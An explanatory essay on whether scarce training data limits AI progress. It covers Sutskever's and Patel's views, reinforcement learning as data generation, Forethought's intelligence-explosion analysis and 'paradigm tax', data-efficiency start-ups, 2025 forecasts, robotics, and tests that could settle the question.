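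If Sutskever is right about generalisation, finding more text would not help much. He doubted that another 100-fold increase in scale would transform what models can do. But he supported his claim about generalisation with examples, not measurements, and said he could not discuss his own ideas for a remedy. He also runs Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion to pursue a different approach. He said that nerve cells may do more computation than people think, in which case part of the human advantage would come from compute.

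### Turning compute into data

Developers have got round the shortage of text mostly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and a score tells it how well it did. Patel describes this as a way of generating training data:

1. Developers write a task along with an automatic check, such as a program to write and the tests it must pass.
2. The model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts.
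3. The check picks out the attempts that succeeded.
4. Training makes the steps in those attempts more likely, much as pretraining makes the next word of a web page more likely.

The method needs a reliable way to check answers, which is easy to write for arithmetic but hard for good judgement. It also needs the model to succeed sometimes. If a model solves a problem on average once in 1,000 attempts, its chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If it solves the problem on average once in a million attempts, that chance is about 0.1%, so it will almost certainly have no successes to learn from.

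Developers therefore also buy worked examples from experts, which raise the model's chance of success until it can learn from practice. Patel points to job listings from Mercor and Surge, two firms in this business. They seek people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to write market research. He says the industry earns billions of dollars a year. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) adds that OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, and that the start-up Mechanize turns real software into practice tasks.

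Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute relative to how much the model learns. Sutskever explained to Patel that, in the usual form, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and it learns nothing until then. He thinks models would learn faster if they could judge partway through whether they were doing well, as a chess player knows at once that losing a piece was bad. So reinforcement learning replaces some human-written data with compute, but it doesn't make a network learn more from each example.

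### Why waste may not matter

Patel thinks people are vastly more data-efficient than models, but that this hardly matters for much office work. A person who had to read every public program on GitHub to become a competent programmer would never get a job, but a model can read them all and then work for millions of customers at once. AI developers can therefore be "ludicrously inefficient" in training and still make a profit.

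Teaching a model a skill is worth it if the cost, *C*, is less than the number of uses, *n*, multiplied by the value of each use, *v*. Suppose the examples and practice for one skill cost $100 million. That is 10 cents a use if the skill is used a billion times, but $10,000 a use if it is used 10,000 times, and few tasks are worth that much.

Data efficiency therefore determines how common a task must be for training a model on it to be profitable. If better methods cut *C* to a tenth, it would become profitable to train models on tasks a tenth as common. On this view, poor data efficiency keeps models from learning many unusual tasks, but it does not stop progress on common ones.

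Nobody knows how long that list is. Patel says it is a question about jobs more than about AI. Some jobs, such as those of bank tellers and travel agents, were routine enough for older machines to take over much of the work. Others, including software engineering in his view, bring problems every day that are unlike anything in the training data. In June 2026 he was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would rise by 2028.

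He may overstate how much training an unusual task requires, since a model can learn some rare skills from its prompt without further training. The limit then applies to skills too large or too subtle to fit in a prompt, and to skills that must last beyond a session, because a model doesn't retain its prompt after the session ends.

Patel also offers some evidence that data matter more than methods. He cites an Epoch AI estimate that openly available models were only about four months behind the best private ones. He says this is because competitors can copy a model's data by collecting its answers, but cannot copy its training tricks. However, competitors who trained on those answers would catch up just as fast if a better training method had produced them, so the small gap doesn't settle whether data or methods matter more.

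### If AI systems do the research

Patel reports that the leading companies plan to automate AI research first, and then have the automated researchers solve data efficiency. Forethought, a research organisation, examined whether a shortage of data would prevent this. The scenario it considers is a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software, the better software makes them better researchers, and progress speeds up without many more chips. It distinguishes three kinds of shortage:

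| Kind of shortage | What is missing | Effect on the explosion, according to Forethought |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More data like the data a company already has | Not significant |
| Quality | Better demonstrations of the same skills | Slower progress once AI passes the best human examples |
| Coverage | Data on skills the dataset lacks | Slower progress early on, when AI invents new techniques |

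Forethought dismisses the first because software progress means getting the same ability from less compute and less data. Research requires more and more experiments, but they can all use the same data.

Data quality is harder to improve. Companies have improved their data by filtering out bad text and paying experts, but both methods rely on what people already know. Once a model is better than the experts, it can't improve by copying them. AI systems would then have to produce better examples than any that exist, for instance by thinking about a problem for a very long time and then training on the result. Forethought thinks they could, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. In some areas, the data are already close to the level of the best people, so if progress hasn't slowed there, the lack of better human examples must have only a small effect.

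The coverage problem, which Forethought calls the "paradigm tax", is that models have trouble with new techniques nobody has written about. Models learn about the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs as well as the paper that introduced it. If an AI system invented something as important, no such body of writing would exist. Adding the system's own account to the next training set would help only a little, because a learner with poor data efficiency needs to see an idea in many settings. The system would have to generate many varied examples, and models often learn less from generated text than from human text. AI could therefore match human researchers on today's methods and fall behind them again on the methods it had just invented.

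Forethought concludes that both problems would slow the explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Suppose three successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each still comes faster than the one before. Forethought would be surprised if data more than doubled the length of the whole process.

This depends on the handicap staying about the same size. If it doubled at each stage, from 1.5 to 3 to 6 times the original duration, the three advances would take 18 months each and nothing would accelerate. Forethought expects a constant handicap because no new technique, whether the first or the tenth, arrives with a body of human writing about it. It also expects better learning methods to remove the paradigm tax eventually. The first point seems right, but a technique that builds on nine others nobody wrote about may still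 be harder to learn than the first was.

The essay itself raises a larger doubt, which is that some improvements to AI software only work when developers also use more compute and more data. It concedes that this "could very plausibly block" the explosion. Forethought classes this as a shortage of compute, but by its own description the improvements also need more data, so the label makes the data problem look smaller without solving it.

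### From the data centre to other jobs

Forethought then asks how AI would learn the rest of the economy's work. Learning methods transfer to new tasks much better than trained networks do. A network trained to play chess cannot play Go, but the same program, AlphaZero, learned both games. The Transformer was first used for text and also works for images, sound and robot control. Forethought expects AI systems to find a learning method at least as data-efficient as people, perhaps a new way of training or a better form of learning within a prompt. It also expects that method to work on jobs it was not developed for.

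With such a method, collecting the data would not take long. A thousand people in one occupation could record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, which would yield about 300 years of experience. Companies might refuse to share data that give them an advantage over competitors. Forethought suggests that an AI company could address this by training a separate model for each customer and promising not to use it elsewhere. Forethought guesses that AI would learn most of the work in competitive industries within a year.

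The history of the Transformer supports only part of this. The architecture carried over from text to images, but it overtook convolutional networks only when trained on far more images than ImageNet contains. A method can work in a new field without being data-efficient there, and Forethought's estimate depends on data efficiency.

The argument also starts from AI that can already do research as well as people. Forethought thinks data shortages might significantly delay AI reaching that level. AI can learn from plenty of existing programs, but there are far fewer records of how good researchers decide what to try next. If practice on one part of research doesn't carry over to others, companies may have to build data for nearly every part. The BabyLM contest provides early and very limited evidence on whether AI can itself improve data efficiency. The AI system behind its leading entry in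 September 2026 had raised its own score only slightly.

### The companies working on better learning

Other researchers want to fix the learning method directly. Gu thinks people have to filter and arrange data because models cannot do it themselves. His remedy is for models to form higher-level abstractions and ignore noise, which he thinks would also make them easier to interpret and better at reasoning, though he admits he can't tell which of these would cause the others.

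In a May 2026 conversation published by The Transcript Desk as *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini models said that humans learn a thousand times more efficiently than language models, and that it would be amazing to get a thousand times as much out of every example. The transcript attributes the remark to Noam Shazeer, while other accounts attribute it to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist.

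Several companies have raised money to work on the problem:

- Flapping Airplanes wants to train models without "ingesting half the internet". The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that it raised $180 million, estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than models, and may replace gradient descent altogether. According to TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026), it had 11 staff and was two months old at the time, and had put off looking for customers.
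- Core Automation, founded by Jerry Tworek, a former senior researcher at OpenAI, is also looking for designs that need much less data.
- Confluence Labs, a company of two people founded in 2025, combines language models with automatic search through possible programs. Y Combinator's *Confluence Labs* describes its intended users as scientists whose progress depends on expensive experiments.

This funding isn't evidence that the problem can be solved, and the largest of the three has no public results yet. NeuronFeed's *Flapping Airplanes* reports that the lab keeps its research directions secret.

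Two other new companies have related but different aims. Adaption Labs is pursuing compute efficiency rather than data efficiency. It raised $50 million to build AI that uses less computing power, according to Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*. Dean left Google in August 2026 to co-found Discovery Loop, which Fortune's *Sudden shakeup at Google DeepMind* (2026) describes as a company for automating research in machine learning, science and engineering. He is therefore closer to betting on Forethought's scenario than on a new learning method of his own.

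Making AI more data-efficient would not necessarily make it cheaper. Aidan Smith, a co-founder of Flapping Airplanes, suspects that data-efficient models could be larger than today's and cost as much to run, citing the human brain as a precedent. The scaling laws support this view, since under them a developer can use less data by adding parameters.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

AI improved very quickly while text was supposedly running out. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared a survey's predictions with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecaster expected the best model to score 40% by the end of 2025, and it scored 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 points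 too low.

Forethought agrees that the limited supply of good web text was a reason for progress to slow in 2025, but finds that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. Models kept improving in 2026. In the May conversation published by The Transcript Desk, one of Google's Gemini leaders said that his company's smaller Flash models kept overtaking the previous generation's larger Pro models, and that the trend seemed to be speeding up.

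None of this required a jump in data efficiency, as far as anyone can tell. Patel doubts that data efficiency has improved much in recent years, and thinks developers have mainly broadened and improved their training data. Forethought finds it unclear how much data efficiency has improved. Koray Kavukcuoglu, another of the Gemini leaders, notes that current models are not much larger than those of three or four years ago but can do far more. Either better data or better methods could explain this. Companies don't publish their data or training methods, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

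The record is evidence against the prediction that a shortage of text would have stalled AI by now. It is much weaker evidence about Sutskever's claim or Patel's unusual tasks, because the tests cover problems whose solutions a computer can check automatically, such as FrontierMath questions and programming tasks. Developers can therefore generate unlimited practice on such problems for reinforcement learning, so fast progress on these tests is expected under all the positions.

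### Robots and other fields short of data

Robots learn more slowly than programs that work on a computer. Patel observes that a person can learn within hours to operate almost any humanoid robot or robot arm by remote control, while AI systems trained on millions of hours of such demonstrations still can't perform complex, open-ended tasks. Since the person and the AI system use the same machine, clumsy hands and poor sensors can't be the whole explanation.

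In 2025, Dean expected progress to come in a similar order. In Sequoia Capital's *Google’s Jeff Dean on the Coming Era of Virtual Engineers*, he saw a reasonably clear path for AI that works on a computer, through more reinforcement learning and more experience. He said robots did not yet quite work in a messy room, but might manage about 20 useful tasks there within a year or two.

Physical practice is slow. A robot making one attempt a minute, day and night, would need nearly two years to make 1,000 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, and the practice would wear it out. A developer can run a million attempts at a programming task in parallel. Simulated practice helps, and Sutskever agrees that it can make robots dexterous. But he thinks researchers are far from being able to train a robot in the real world to pick up a new skill as quickly as a person does.

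Laboratory science has the same difficulty, because each example may be an experiment that takes weeks. Where the physical laws are exact, as with the forces between atoms, building a symmetry into the model can make up for part of the shortage. Rare objects in photographs are harder to deal with, because curation can only pick out useful pictures that are already in the pool.

### What would settle it

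Each position predicts something that researchers could check, in some cases with experiments that they could run now.

- **Spending on data.** In 2024 companies spent far more on compute than on data, and Villalobos and colleagues expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. If the sums paid to experts stay small beside the cost of chips, the shortage is not yet severe.
- **The price of the next skill.** Patel's view implies that a new skill will go on needing hundreds of experts, however many skills a model already has. If the number falls steadily, models are learning to generalise, and the list of unusual tasks will shrink without a new method.
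- **Transfer from practice.** Developers could train a model by reinforcement learning on programming alone, and test it on work that nobody can check automatically, such as planning a research project. Sutskever's account predicts little improvement.
- **A technique without a literature.** Researchers could give a model the original paper on a method invented after its training data ended, and compare how well it uses that method with how well it uses an older one of similar difficulty. The difference would be a direct measure of the paradigm tax.
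- **A fixed ration of data.** Contests like BabyLM hold the amount of text constant, so extra data cannot explain a gain. If Flapping Airplanes or anyone else has found a much better way to learn, an entry trained on 100 million words should show it, above all on the tests of everyday knowledge where the current entries are close to guessing.
- **Hours per task for a robot.** If a robot in a room it has never seen needs a few hours of demonstration for a new task, as a person needs a few hours to learn the controls, data efficiency has improved where brute force has so far failed.
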